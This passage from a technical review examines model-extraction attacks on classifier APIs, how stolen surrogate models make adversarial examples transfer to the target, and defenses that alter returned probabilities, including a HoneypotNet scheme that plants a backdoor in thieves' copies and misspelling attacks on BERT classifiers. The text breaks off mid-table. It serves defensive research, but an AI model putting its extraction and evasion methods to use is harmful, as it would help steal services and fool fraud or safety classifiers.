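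The comparison between gradient steps and colour changes is also flawed, because the gradient method moved images further at each step (64 brightness levels out of 255, against about 25). But the contrast was even greater in a separate comparison with steps of equal size. Gradient steps gave 50.8 percent agreement and 76.3 percent targeted transfer, while colour changes gave 63.9 percent agreement and 9.5 percent targeted transfer.

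This is probably because the surrogate learns different things from the two kinds of query. Juuti and colleagues suspect that random colour changes helped the surrogate cope with differences in contrast between the attacker's photographs and the target's training images. That improves its answers on ordinary photographs. Gradient steps produce queries the same way an attacker produces adversarial examples, so the surrogate learns how the target responds to the kind of change the attacker will later make.

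The 84.8 percent also contrasts with the near-total failure of targeted transfer that Liu, Chen and colleagues found between independently trained models. The tasks, image sizes and budgets differ too much for a direct comparison. Still, extraction probably helps targeted attacks more than untargeted ones, in which case a defense against extraction could also weaken targeted attacks more.

### What a large budget does to the rates

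Juuti and colleagues allowed changes of up to 64/255, a quarter of the full brightness range. They chose this limit because it was the middle of the values Papernot and colleagues had tested, and they did not study how the altered images looked to people. The limit is eight times the one in the vision-language experiments. By the straight-line formula, a surrogate therefore needs only an eighth of the alignment it would need at the smaller limit to raise the target's loss by the same amount.

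At this budget, untargeted attacks on traffic signs succeeded with almost any surrogate. The success rate was already 91 percent after 215 photographs and label-only answers. After about 110,000 queries, it was 98 to 100 percent for every method of choosing queries, though the surrogates' agreement with the target model ranged from 26 to 64 percent. A defense could have cut agreement by more than half without visibly changing the success rate of untargeted attacks.

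On digits, random noise with the same size limit fooled the target 7.5 percent of the time, against 57.4 percent for the best attack on the same surrogate, so the size of the change alone does not explain the attack's success. Juuti and colleagues published that control only for digits, so it isn't clear how much of the near-perfect rate on traffic signs was due to the surrogates. They also started the attacks from photographs that the surrogate had trained on, and transfer from new photographs could be lower.

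Transfer also depends on how the attacker crafts the images. On that digit surrogate, a single-step attack reached only 24.4 percent untargeted transfer, less than half the rate of the best multi-step method. A defense tested only against the single-step attack could therefore look better than it is. Testing only at a very large perturbation budget can make a defense look worse than it is. For example, a defense that halved the cosine might make no difference at 64/255 but make the attack fail at 8/255.

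### Copies with the wrong architecture

Juuti and colleagues found that untargeted transfer dropped in 19 of 20 cases where the surrogate's architecture differed from the target's. Relative to the rate for a matching architecture, two of the drops were under 1 percent and the other 17 ranged from 25 to 85 percent. The largest drop, from 78.4 percent to about 12, came with a one-layer surrogate and a three-layer target. In the one exception, a four-layer surrogate did slightly better against a five-layer target than a five-layer surrogate did.

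A surrogate more complex than its target was usually still a good copy, and so still valuable as a product, but its attacks often transferred much less. This is the reverse of what happened with the traffic signs. For example, transfer fell from 64.6 percent to about 16 percent when the surrogate had four layers and the target had two.

Even when the surrogate and target had the same number of layers, transfer fell from 99.4 percent with one layer to 15.5 percent with five. A one-layer network computes its scores as weighted sums, so the direction that favours one class over another is the same at every input, and a surrogate that has learned this direction can use it on any input. The gradients of deeper networks vary from input to input, so a surrogate must learn much more to match them.

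These results may not conflict with the finding of Demontis and colleagues that simple surrogates transfer better. Demontis and colleagues compared simple and complex versions of the same kind of model, and they warn against comparing complexity across different kinds. Juuti and colleagues changed the architecture. An attacker might do best with a strongly regularized surrogate of the right architecture, though neither study tested that combination.

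An attacker who doesn't know the target's architecture can try several. Once the attacker has recorded the target's answers, training five surrogates on them takes no more queries than training one, and crafting images against several models at once made targeted attacks transfer on ImageNet. Keeping the architecture secret therefore probably helps less than it appears to in tests with a single surrogate.

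### Nearly exact copies

At the other extreme, Jagielski and colleagues recovered the target's weights and found that every adversarial example transferred. Their perturbation budgets were much smaller than those of Juuti and colleagues, at 0.1 for digits and 0.03 for small colour photographs on a scale from 0 to 1. Every example transferred even from the copy of their largest digit network, which disagreed with the original on about 0.7 percent of test images. With a copy this close, the cosine is practically 1 at almost every input, so an attack on the copy is in effect a white-box attack on the target.

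Surrogates made by ordinary training can't match the original as closely. Jagielski and colleagues trained one group of surrogates with the same starting weights as the original and the same order of training examples, so the only randomness left came from small variations in how the hardware does arithmetic. These surrogates matched the original on only 73.6 percent of adversarial inputs.

The 73.6 percent is how often the copies gave the same answer as the original on inputs the researchers crafted on the original. It is not a transfer rate, because a surrogate attack crafts its inputs on the copy, and an untargeted attack doesn't need the same wrong answer from both models.

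### Why accuracy is a poor guide

Wallace and colleagues expect a closer copy to make a better basis for attacks, and the same expectation appears in the work of Jagielski and colleagues and in *Extracting Cloud-based Model with Prior Knowledge* (2023). It is plainly right for a nearly exact copy, and also at the other extreme, where a surrogate has learned nothing. In the traffic-sign tests, a surrogate trained only on artificial inputs, most of them near its own decision boundary, scored 0.2 percent agreement and 2.1 percent targeted transfer.

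Between those extremes, agreement mostly measures how many correct answers the copy and the target share, which an attacker doesn't need. The target is usually right about most test images, so a copy can score well just by being right about them too. Oliynyk and colleagues found that copies of one image classifier reproduced 98 percent of its correct answers but only 51 percent of its mistakes. Even those mistakes were on ordinary images, while an attack depends on how the target responds to images altered on purpose.

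A fall in the surrogate's accuracy therefore doesn't show whether transfer has fallen. A defense may make the surrogate misclassify ordinary images but leave its gradient pointing in the right direction for an attack. Withholding probabilities seems to have the opposite effect, spoiling the gradient while barely changing accuracy. Readers often can't tell from published results which has happened. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025), a review of model stealing, notes that attacks through surrogates are often hard to compare with work on stealing because the two have different purposes and measures of success.

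A provider can test whether its own defense stops transferred attacks more easily than an attacker can. Because it has the target's weights, it can train surrogates on its defended answers and compute the cosine directly. Demontis and colleagues describe this measurement as extremely fast because it requires no attack. Since the cosine can mislead at large budgets, the provider would also need to run targeted and untargeted attacks from those surrogates at several budgets, and compare them with attacks from surrogates that were never trained on its answers.

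## How altered outputs are meant to spoil the copy

Every method of altering the returned probabilities must limit the changes so that the service stays useful to honest customers. Some methods keep the top label the same, while others allow a small loss of accuracy or cap the total change in the probabilities. The examples below apply each method to the photograph that the road-sign service scores as 0.60 stop, 0.30 yield and 0.10 speed limit.

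### Fewer digits, fewer classes, or only a label

Exact digits matter most to an attacker who wants to solve for the target's weights. In the simplified road-sign service, each score is a weighted sum of 3,072 input numbers plus a constant. The logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities equals the difference between their scores, so each answer gives the attacker a linear equation for the difference between the stop and yield weights. With 3,073 suitable queries, the attacker can solve for that difference. Suppose the unrounded probabilities are 0.6037 for stop and 0.2981 for yield, which makes the difference between their scores 0.706. If the service rounds to two decimals, the attacker calculates 0.693 instead, and the equation is slightly wrong.

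Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, tried an equation-solving attack on logistic regressions that returned rounded probabilities. Rounding to four or five decimals made no difference, while two or three weakened the attack but still left it far better than one that used only labels. Rounding worked better for decision trees, because the attack on them used exact probabilities to tell one part of the tree from another. Rounding to three or four decimals was enough to undermine that attack for most of the trees tested.

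Rounding a model's outputs does little to stop an attacker from training a neural network on them. *ES Attack* (2020), which extracts models using synthetic images, found that rounding to two decimals raised the surrogate's best accuracy by 0.55 percent on average. Rounding to one decimal weakened the attack but did not stop it.

Truncation means returning only the probabilities of the most likely classes. Returning the top two of three classes hides nothing, since the third probability is whatever remains. When there are thousands of classes, returning the top two hides most of the probabilities, but the ratio between those two still reveals the gap between the leading classes, which an attacker often wants to close. Mazeika, Li and Forsyth (2022), in *How to Steer Your Adversary*, reported that OpenAI's API returned 2 percent of the available values and AI21 Studio's returned 0.03 percent.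 They object that truncation deprives honest customers of information about the model's uncertainty.

A label-only service returns only the top class, such as "stop". The attacker no longer learns that "yield" came second, or by how much, and has to find the boundary between classes by querying many inputs. For two-class linear models, Tramèr and colleagues needed 827 label-only queries on average to match the target on over 99 percent of test inputs. Logistic regressions with more classes took 26,000 on average, about 100 times as many as when the service returned probabilities. Small neural networks took about 108,000, and the researchers doubted that copying a model with that many queries still cost less than paying to use the service normally. Saving money may not matter to an attacker who wants to fool a fraud or intrusion detector.

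### Temperature and random noise

A service can divide every score by a number *T*, called the temperature, before it computes the probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*)

The answer for the stop sign flattens to 0.473, 0.334 and 0.193 with *T* = 2, and sharpens to 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 with *T* = 0.5. The top label never changes. *T* scales all the gaps between scores by the same factor, so an attacker who guesses *T* can undo the change exactly.

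A very high temperature is harder to undo if the service also rounds its probabilities. With *T* = 100, the probabilities are 0.336, 0.334 and 0.330, and rounding to two decimals leaves yield and speed limit tied at 0.33. The service is as accurate as before, but its probabilities are almost useless. Mazeika and colleagues point out that such a defense can seem to do little harm if its designers count only wrong labels, so they also add up the size of the change in each class's probability.

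Random noise has to be large to hide much, and large noise changes labels. If the service adds −0.25, 0.20 and 0.05 to probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, it returns 0.35, 0.50 and 0.15, and the top label changes to "yield". Lee, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Defending Against Machine Learning Model Stealing Attacks Using Deceptive Perturbations*, tested this kind of noise as a comparison for their own method. On clothing images, noise that cut the copy's agreement with the undefended model from 95 to 9 percent also changed 44 percent of the service's answers. On handwritten digits, the noise harmed customers but not the copy, which agreed with the undefended model 38 percentage points more often than the noisy service did.

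Lee and colleagues also tried noise that never changed the order of the classes. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, it reduced the copy's agreement from 82 to 46 percent. On the clothing images it had no effect, and they called the method unpredictable.

### Misleading probabilities under a correct label

The method that Lee and colleagues proposed, reverse sigmoid, replaces random noise with a fixed distortion that is hard to reverse. They started from the training loss that an attacker minimises and asked which change to the probabilities would raise it most without changing the top class. Their approximate answer is to lower the largest probability and raise the small ones:

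*ŷ*ⱼ = α [*y*ⱼ − β (*s*(γ *s*⁻¹(*y*ⱼ)) − ½)]

Here *y*ⱼ is the true probability of class *j*, and *s* is the sigmoid function, *s*(*t*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The provider chooses β, which sets the strength of the distortion, and γ, which sets its shape. The factor α makes the altered probabilities add up to 1.

With β = 1 and γ = 0.2, the probabilities for the uncertain stop sign change only moderately, from 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 to 0.51, 0.30 and 0.18. They change more for a photograph that the model easily recognises. If the true probabilities are 0.98, 0.015 and 0.005, the service returns 0.63, 0.17 and 0.20. "Stop" is still the top answer, but "speed limit" now ranks above "yield". The attacker can't recover the true probabilities just by inverting the formula, because two different true probabilities can produce the same altered one.

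For copies made with 19,200 queries, the defense cut agreement with the target from 93 to 68 percent on digits, from 82 to 40 percent on CIFAR-10 and from 48 to 2 percent on a similar collection with 100 classes. The target's own accuracy fell by 2 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and hardly at all elsewhere. However, the formula doesn't strictly guarantee that the top label stays the same, and on CIFAR-10 the defense changed it for 15 percent of images. The defense also needs confident answers to distort, so it did almost nothing for a model with 24 percent accuracy, which seldom gave them.

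### Training on the label alone

An attacker can get around any label-preserving defense by discarding the probabilities and training only on the top label. If the service returns 0.63, 0.17 and 0.20, the attacker records only "stop". Lee and colleagues acknowledge this and treat label-only training as the best attack that such a defense can't prevent. On CIFAR-10, attackers who knew about the defense and tried to model or reverse it reached at most 22 percent agreement. An attacker who kept only the labels reached 78 percent, close to the 82 percent for an undefended service.

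The defense still raises the number of queries an attacker needs. To reach 78 percent agreement on CIFAR-10, the attacker needed 19,200 labels instead of 4,800 full answers. The difference was much larger for digits, where 300 full answers gave 97 percent agreement and 19,200 labels gave 96 percent. Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation*, allowed attackers 50,000 queries and found that reverse sigmoid was only marginally better than no defense once the attacker switched to labels.

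Sanyal, Addepalli and Babu (2022), in *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting*, showed that an attacker can train an accurate surrogate from the target's labels without any of the target's training data. They trained an image generator alongside the surrogate and rewarded it for producing images that the surrogate spread evenly over the classes. The target labelled the images, and the surrogate trained on those labels. On CIFAR-10, the surrogate reached 92.1 percent accuracy when the process started from photographs of unrelated objects and 84.5 percent when it started from only computer-drawn shapes, against the target's 95.6 percent. With 100 classes, the surrogate reached 72.8 percent starting from photographs and 43.6 percent starting from shapes.

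These attacks took about eight million queries, compared with four billion for the earlier method that Sanyal and colleagues set out to improve. At the prices Lee and colleagues quoted in 2018, $1 to $10 per thousand queries, eight million queries would cost $8,000 to $80,000. The 45,000 label-only queries that Oliynyk and colleagues allowed themselves would cost at most $450. However, when Oliynyk and colleagues reviewed 44 papers on copying image classifiers, they found that every paper that compared labels with probabilities got better surrogates from probabilities.

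### Changing the direction of each training step

To do more than remove the probabilities, a defense must sometimes change the label. Prediction poisoning, which Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz introduced in 2019, chooses its changes based on how the surrogate learns. A surrogate trains by adjusting its weights slightly after each answer. For a returned answer *y*, the adjustment points along *y*ᵀ*G*, where *G* has one row per class, giving the weight change that makes that class more likely. The provider searches for an altered answer that turns this adjustment as far as possible from the direction the unaltered answer would give.

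Suppose an untrained surrogate gives each of the three road signs a probability of one third. To keep the arithmetic small, look only at how one training step pushes its three scores. The push is proportional to the returned probabilities minus the surrogate's current ones. The true answer (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) pushes the scores by (0.27, −0.03, −0.23), which raises stop and lowers speed limit. As Kariyappa and Qureshi describe the method, the provider mixes the true answer *y* with a poisonous one, η:

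*y*′ = (1 − α) *y* + α η

α is the share of poison in the mixture. If η puts all its probability on "speed limit" and α is 0.3, the service returns (0.42, 0.21, 0.37). The label is still "stop", but the push on the surrogate becomes (0.09, −0.12, 0.04), 70 degrees away from the true one. If α is 0.5, the service returns (0.30, 0.15, 0.55). This trains the surrogate away from the right answer, but it also gives honest customers the wrong label, "speed limit".

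An attacker who kept only the label from the milder answer would push the copy in a direction about 23 degrees from the true one, so discarding the probabilities would help in this example. It helps less often in practice. Kariyappa and Qureshi found that attackers who queried with unrelated photographs did better with the poisoned probabilities than with only the top labels, apparently because the poisoned answers still contained a good deal of accurate information. When the researchers increased the poisoning until the service's own accuracy fell to zero, copies of the digit and flower classifiers were still right about half the time.

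Prediction poisoning is also slow, because the provider has to compute a separate row of *G* for every class. Gradient redirection, the method of Mazeika and colleagues, avoids this by choosing a direction *z* in advance and pushing the surrogate's weights that way. It solves

maximise ⟨*G*ᵀ*ỹ*, *z*⟩, subject to ‖*ỹ* − *y*‖₁ ≤ ε

where *ỹ* is the altered answer, which must still be a valid list of probabilities, and ε caps the total change. The best solution is simple. The provider gives each class a value according to how much it pushes the weights along *z*, then moves up to ε/2 of probability from the least valuable classes to the most valuable one. If speed limit has the highest value, stop the lowest, and ε is 0.2, the answer becomes (0.50, 0.30, 0.20).

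Mazeika and colleagues use the same *z* for every query so the small pushes add up over training instead of cancelling. They don't have the attacker's surrogate, so they compute *G* on a stand-in trained on the attacker's queries. Their experiments assume that all those queries arrive before the attacker starts training, which makes the stand-in more accurate than a provider could expect in live use.

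Without a defense, an attacker with relevant photographs had a 9 percent error rate on CIFAR-10. When Mazeika and colleagues allowed the target to lose one percentage point of accuracy, gradient redirection raised the attacker's error to 16.4 percent and prediction poisoning raised it to 12.6 percent. When they instead capped the average total change in the probabilities at 0.1, none of the defenses they compared raised it above 9.5 percent. A provider whose customers need probabilities close to the true ones can therefore do very little to protect the model by altering its outputs.

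### Wrong answers for unfamiliar inputs

Kariyappa and Qureshi tried to confine the damage to attackers. Their defense, Adaptive Misinformation, assumes that an attacker lacks good data and has to query with artificial or unrelated images, on which the target is usually less confident. The service mixes its real model *f* with a second model *f̂* that the provider has trained to give wrong answers:

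*y*′ = (1 − α) *f*(*x*) + α *f̂*(*x*), with α = 1 / (1 + exp(ν(*y*max − τ)))

Here *y*max is the largest probability in the true answer, and τ is a threshold. Because ν is 1,000, the service in effect switches between the models. With a threshold of 0.5, the stop sign scored at 0.60 gets its true answer, while a photograph of a cat scored at 0.40 gets a false one. With a threshold of 0.7, the stop sign gets a false answer too. The customers who get false answers are those with blurred, dark or otherwise difficult photographs. The provider sets the threshold so that accuracy on ordinary test images stays above a chosen level.

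On flower photographs, Adaptive Misinformation cut the copy's accuracy to 14.3 percent, compared with 63.6 percent under prediction poisoning. Both defenses lowered the service's own accuracy from 98.2 percent to about 91 percent. Against the attack from the 2016 demonstration, which starts from real examples and alters them, Adaptive Misinformation did only about as well as prediction poisoning, or slightly better.

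*D-ADD* (2025) also restricts poisoning to suspicious queries, on the argument that a service that poisons every answer can only do so mildly. Such a defense depends on how well it recognises attackers. Someone preparing adversarial stop signs will usually have photographs of stop signs and could use those as queries, which might not look suspicious.

Wu, Fu and colleagues, in *Efficient Model Stealing Defense with Noise Transition Matrix*, compared several defenses under both assumptions about the attacker's data. Their own method multiplies the probabilities by a fixed table that moves part of each class's probability to other classes. A table for the road-sign service might turn (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) into (0.43, 0.25, 0.32), which keeps "stop" as the most probable class but moves "speed limit" from third to second. They optimised the table to spoil a simulated attacker's copy while mostly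 preserving the service's labels.

The table below gives the surrogate's accuracy on CIFAR-10 when each defense costs the target one percentage point of accuracy.

| Defense | Attacker has relevant photographs | Attacker has unrelated photographs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 91.78% | 85.17% |
| Random wrong class mixed into the answer | 88.99% | 84.17% |
| Prediction poisoning | 88.67% | 80.57% |
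| Adaptive Misinformation | 87.55% | 77.10% |
| Gradient redirection | 87.29% | 77.42% |
| Fixed table (Wu and colleagues) | 84.10% | 61.79% |

When the attacker had relevant photographs, the defenses lowered the surrogate's accuracy by 3 to 8 percentage points. Mixing in a random wrong class did nearly as well as prediction poisoning, which takes far more computation. Gradient redirection had a smaller effect here than in its designers' tests, which used a different network. The fixed table did best, but it may be easier to reverse than these tests suggest. Researchers who train models on badly labelled data already have methods for estimating such tables, and an attacker with some correctly labelled photographs could try them.

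### Whether a useful model must leak

*Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2018) gives a theoretical argument that no defense of this kind can succeed completely. It treats extraction as active learning, in which a learner chooses which examples to have labelled. For example, a classifier might call an image "day" if its brightness is above some threshold between 0 and 1. Learning that threshold to within 0.001 from random images takes on the order of a thousand labels. An attacker who can choose the brightness needs only about ten, because each query halves the remaining interval.

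Occasional false answers slow this attacker down but don't stop the attack. If the service answers at random with some fixed probability but is still right more often than wrong, the attacker can average out the errors by asking more questions. For linear two-class models, Chandrasekaran and colleagues estimated that this kind of randomness raised the cost of extraction through Amazon from $0.09 to $3.65. At Amazon's listed price of $0.0001 per prediction, those amounts buy 900 and 36,500 queries. A more careful defense, which varied its false answers with the input, resisted the active learners but failed against ordinary training on a fixed set of queries.

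Chandrasekaran and colleagues concluded that a defender might have to sacrifice accuracy to prevent extraction. As Sanyal and colleagues summarise the theory, a reasonably accurate model always leaks information, and an attacker can extract the model within some number of queries.

The argument relies on demanding assumptions: the attacker can query any input, knows what family of models the target belongs to, and can ask enough questions before anyone closes the account. The results showing that extraction takes few queries are also for linear models. For a large neural network, the required number of queries could be finite but far more than any attacker could make. The theory therefore rules out perfect protection by altered answers, but it doesn't show that extraction is always practical.

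*Beyond Labeling Oracles* (2023) disputes the practical evidence for cheap extraction. It argues that much of the reported success comes from the data researchers give their attackers, and that work on active learning reports less impressive results in comparable settings. If an attacker already has thousands of relevant photographs, a good surrogate may depend little on the target's answers. That would reassure a company worried about theft more than one worried about adversarial examples, because the attacker could use the same photographs to train a surrogate that no output defense affects.

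The theory also concerns copying the target, which, as Tramèr and colleagues noted, seems harder than evading it.

### Weight updates and input gradients

Lee, Kariyappa, Mazeika, Wu and their colleagues all mention adversarial attacks as a danger of stolen models, but they judge their defenses by the copy's accuracy or its agreement with the original model. The training-based methods try to disrupt the copy's weight updates, whereas the transfer of adversarial examples depends on the copy's input gradients. Both are computed from the same loss, but disrupting the weight updates does not necessarily disrupt the input gradients.

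Temperature is the clearest example of an alteration that can change the surrogate without changing the direction of the attack. A surrogate that perfectly reproduces answers given at *T* = 2 has score gaps half the size of the target's, so its weights may be quite different. But the change to the photograph that closes the gap between the stop and yield scores fastest is exactly the same for both models.

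Something similar holds whenever the alteration depends only on the true probabilities, as in reverse sigmoid and the fixed table of Wu and colleagues. The photograph affects the altered answer only through the target's probabilities, so a surrogate that copies the altered answers perfectly has gradients that are combinations of the target's gradients. The defense can change how those gradients are combined but can't introduce an unrelated direction. If it makes "speed limit" look like the runner-up, it may spoil a targeted attack that aims for "yield" and leave an untargeted attack as dangerous as before.

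A distortion can also reverse the gradient. If the service had only two classes, stop and yield, and used reverse sigmoid at the settings above, the returned probability of "stop" would rise with the true probability up to a true value of about 0.95 and then fall. For a photograph above that point, a surrogate that copied the altered answers perfectly would have a gradient pointing exactly the wrong way, and following it would make the target more certain of "stop". That would protect the target from a naive attacker, but not from one who tried the opposite direction or trained the surrogate on labels.

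A surrogate trained only on labels can differ from its target in ways that accuracy may not show. Lee and colleagues found that even when such a surrogate had learned most of the target's top answers, its probabilities were noticeably different. They suggested that this could matter especially to an attacker who wants adversarial examples, but they didn't test it. Sanyal and colleagues, by contrast, used the gradients of a label-only surrogate to steer their image generator, reasoning that the surrogate learns to imitate the target's gradients. The generator worked, which is encouraging for an attacker, though they didn't measure how closely the gradients matched.

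Prediction poisoning, gradient redirection and Adaptive Misinformation could damage input gradients more, because their altered answers depend on a second network as well as on the target. Adaptive Misinformation is perhaps the most promising because it gives false answers on inputs where the target is unsure. Those include many inputs near the boundary between classes, where an attacker most needs to know how the target behaves. Transfer still has to be measured to find out whether these defenses reduce it.

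### Planting a weakness in the surrogate

In *HoneypotNet*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025) try to plant a backdoor in the surrogate. A backdoored model behaves normally until a particular pattern, the trigger, appears in the image, and then returns a class that the provider chose. The provider can use the backdoor to recognise a stolen model or to make it fail. Because attackers supply their own images, the provider has to plant the backdoor entirely through the answers it returns.

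The method replaces the target model's final layer with a honeypot layer and tunes it over 30 cycles. In each cycle, the provider first trains a small shadow model on the honeypot layer's outputs, imitating an attacker. It then searches for a single patch that makes the shadow model predict a chosen class whatever the image shows. Finally, it adjusts the honeypot layer to match the original model on clean images but favor the chosen class when the patch is present. After the last cycle, the outputs for ordinary images reflect this bias enough for a surrogate trained on them to learn it.

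Wang and colleagues tested HoneypotNet against five extraction methods on four image collections, with 30,000 queries each. The trigger worked on 57 to 92 percent of images given to the surrogates. The surrogates' ordinary accuracy never fell by as much as 5 percentage points, and it rose in one case, so an attacker would have little reason for suspicion. The defense also worked against *Black-Box Dissector* (2021), a method that uses only labels, with the trigger succeeding on 79 to 92 percent of images. The poison must therefore reach the labels too, so the usual objection that attackers can discard the probabilities doesn't apply to HoneypotNet.

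Wang and colleagues didn't test whether adversarial examples crafted on a poisoned surrogate still fool the target. The planted weakness might make these examples fail by drawing the attacker towards patterns that work only on the surrogate. But the trigger is a small patch, 6 by 6 pixels on the smaller images, in which the pixels may change completely. An attacker who makes slight changes across the whole image might never produce anything like it, and the surrogate's gradients could be as useful for attacking the target as they would be without the poisoning.

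The defense might even help the attacker, because the honeypot layer is part of the deployed service and is trained to respond to the trigger. Wang and colleagues say that the defense adds no security risk to the target because the backdoor is confined to that layer. But when they tested different patch sizes on CIFAR-10, the deployed model itself became abruptly more vulnerable once the patch was larger than 6 by 6 pixels. An attacker could search the surrogate for a patch that works on every image, find something close to the trigger, and try it on the original. A provider would need to test that attack before adopting the defense.

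## Experiments that measured transfer with an output defense in place

Testing whether an output defense weakens adversarial attacks requires training one surrogate on defended outputs and another on undefended ones, then attacking the target with adversarial examples built on each. Few researchers have done this. Their experiments covered text classifiers, image classifiers and a translation model. Withholding or altering outputs usually lowered the transfer rate, by between almost nothing and 32 percentage points, but no defense stopped an attack that worked without it.

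### Text classifiers

He and colleagues trained BERT on four tasks: judging the sentiment of Trustpilot and Yelp reviews, and sorting AG News stories and blog posts by topic. Their attacker built a surrogate by training the same public BERT model on the target's answers to other texts, such as Amazon reviews or CNN stories. The attacker sent as many queries as the target had training examples, from 7,098 for the blogs to 520,000 for Yelp. It then used the surrogate's gradients to find the most influential words in a text and misspelled them. The transfer rate is the share of these misspelled texts that the target got wrong.

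The table gives the transfer rate on each task, and the accuracy of both models on AG News.

| Defense | Trustpilot | Yelp | AG News | Blogs | Surrogate accuracy, AG News | Target accuracy, AG News |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 48.6% | 35.5% | 47.5% | 64.9% | 90.5% | 94.5% |
| Labels only | 40.2% | 21.6% | 33.0% | 51.4% | 90.0% | 94.5% |
| Sharper probabilities (*T* = 0.5) | 50.9% | 20.6% | 33.1% | 61.5% | 90.3% | 94.5% |
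| Flatter probabilities (*T* = 5) | 58.7% | 36.1% | 53.3% | 66.7% | 90.9% | 94.5% |
| Light noise (0.05) | 55.0% | 29.2% | 40.3% | 64.0% | 90.1% | 94.3% |
| Moderate noise (0.20) | 49.7% | 25.4% | 35.4% | 52.2% | 90.2% | 94.3% |
| Heavy noise (0.50) | 28.3% | 16.6% | 20.0% | 32.8% | 89.0% | 76.4% |

Returning only labels cut the transfer rate from 35.5 to 21.6 percent on Yelp and from 47.5 to 33.0 percent on AG News. The surrogate's accuracy fell by half a percentage point or less on both tasks, so a provider that judged the defense by accuracy alone would have missed the drop in transfer.

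A label probably hides how close each text is to the boundary between two classes. If the target gives two news stories probabilities of 0.55 and 0.99 for "business", a label-only attacker sees "business" both times. The surrogate still learns the right topic, but it learns less about which words bring a story close to another topic, and those are the words an attacker wants to change.

The paper gives only one result for each setting, so the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance. The drop on Yelp is too large to dismiss as chance. If the researchers crafted one example from each of the 1,000 test reviews, the random choice of reviews would rarely produce a gap of more than about 4 points, though randomness in training could add to that.

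Moderate noise lowered transfer by 10 to 13 points on every task except Trustpilot, and reduced the target's accuracy by less than 2 points. Given this and the label-only results, He and colleagues' verdict seems too harsh.

Flatter probabilities raised transfer on all four tasks, by 10 points on Trustpilot. An attacker who receives ordinary probabilities can flatten them before training, so the undefended rates in the first row understate what a skilled attacker could achieve. Returning only labels lowers transfer by 14.5 to 20.3 points from the flattened rates, compared with 8.4 to 14.5 points from the first row. The benefit of sharper probabilities would disappear against an attacker who guessed the temperature and reversed it.

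The figures for heavy noise are hard to interpret. The noisy AG News target misclassified 23.6 percent of ordinary stories but, according to the table, only 20.0 percent of misspelled ones. The Trustpilot and blog results show the same pattern. He and colleagues may have tested the misspelled texts on the target without its noise, or left out texts that the noisy target already got wrong, but they don't explain the difference. The label-only results don't have this problem because that defense leaves the target's top answers unchanged.

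### The missing baseline

He and colleagues wanted to show that extraction makes a target more vulnerable, so they compared their attack with three others. On AG News, their attack transferred 47.5 percent of the time and the others 16.1 to 25.6 percent. But the other attacks' rates rose to 24.7 to 35.3 percent when the researchers trained the surrogate on five times as many queries, so those attacks evidently used the extracted surrogate too and differed only in how they altered the text. The comparison therefore doesn't measure how well an attack would transfer from a model that had never learned from the target.

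Even without that baseline, the formula (*s* − *d*) / (*s* − *b*) gives a minimum for the share of extraction's contribution that a defense removes, because the share is smallest when the baseline *b* is zero. For label-only output, the minimum is 14.5 / 47.5, or 31 percent, on AG News, 39 percent on Yelp, 21 percent on the blogs and 17 percent on Trustpilot. If an unrelated model's examples fooled the AG News target 20 percent of the time, the share removed would be 14.5 / 27.5, or 53 percent.

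An attacker could recover some of the lost transfer by making more queries, but He and colleagues tested the defenses only at the smaller query budget. Without a defense, five times as many queries raised transfer by 6 to 12 points on three tasks and lowered it slightly on Trustpilot. On AG News the gain was 6.1 points, less than half of what the attacker lost to label-only output. If extra queries help as much when they return only labels, the attacker would recover those 6.1 points by spending $560 instead of $112 at the Google prices the paper quotes.

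A mismatch between the surrogate's and target's architectures lowered transfer about as much as withholding probabilities did. When the surrogate was still BERT but the target was a version of the public language models RoBERTa or XLNet, transfer on AG News was between 27.7 and 36.4 percent. The surrogate's accuracy stayed within about a point of its usual level. Transfer may also have been lower because those targets are less affected by misspellings, and nobody tested a mismatched surrogate trained on labels alone.

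### Digits and traffic signs

Juuti and colleagues compared label outputs with probability outputs on image classifiers. Their attacker had 50 photographs of each digit or each type of traffic sign, knew the target's architecture, sent the target no artificial images, and could change each pixel by up to 64/255. They measured transfer as the share of adversarial images made from the attacker's own photographs that fooled the target.

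On digits, untargeted transfer was 48 percent when the model returned labels and 65 percent when it returned probabilities. With only five photographs per digit, untargeted transfer was about 20 percent in both cases, so the attacker needed a fair number of answers before the probabilities helped. Targeted transfer was 16 percent with labels and 20 percent with probabilities.

On traffic signs, untargeted attacks from label-only surrogates already succeeded more than 90 percent of the time at this large perturbation budget, so training the surrogate on probabilities raised their success rate by at most 4 points. The label-only surrogate's disadvantage was visible only in targeted attacks, whose success rate rose from 25 to 35 percent with probabilities.

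Juuti and colleagues didn't test a surrogate trained without the target's answers, but their label-only result on digits may be close to what that test would have shown. The target classified about 98 percent of test digits correctly, so its labels for the attacker's 500 photographs would have been nearly the same as labels the attacker assigned by eye. A surrogate trained on the attacker's own labels should therefore have matched the label-only result, with about 48 percent of its adversarial examples transferring. If so, withholding the probabilities removed nearly all of the transfer that extraction added in this test.

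That reasoning fails once the attacker also queries artificial images, because a person can't predict how the target will label them. In another test, the attacker started with 100 images of digits and generated the rest of the 102,400 queries. The best surrogate trained on labels alone reached 82.6 percent untargeted transfer, compared with 65 percent for one trained on 500 answers that included probabilities. The methods for crafting adversarial examples differed slightly, but the gap is large enough to suggest that many labels can more than make up for missing probabilities.

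### A larger gap on colour photographs

In *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared their attack with five older ones on CIFAR-10, using 150,000 queries and a perturbation budget of 8/255. Their attack first trains a surrogate on pictures from an image generator, using the class name in each prompt as the label, and then trains it further on the target's answers to such pictures. The researchers started untargeted attacks only from correctly classified images, and counted successes as a share of all the adversarial examples they made.

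The table sets their multi-step attacks beside the results of Juuti and colleagues. TEBA was the strongest of the older attacks.

| Target and surrogate | Type of attack | Transfer with labels only | Transfer with probabilities | Gap in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
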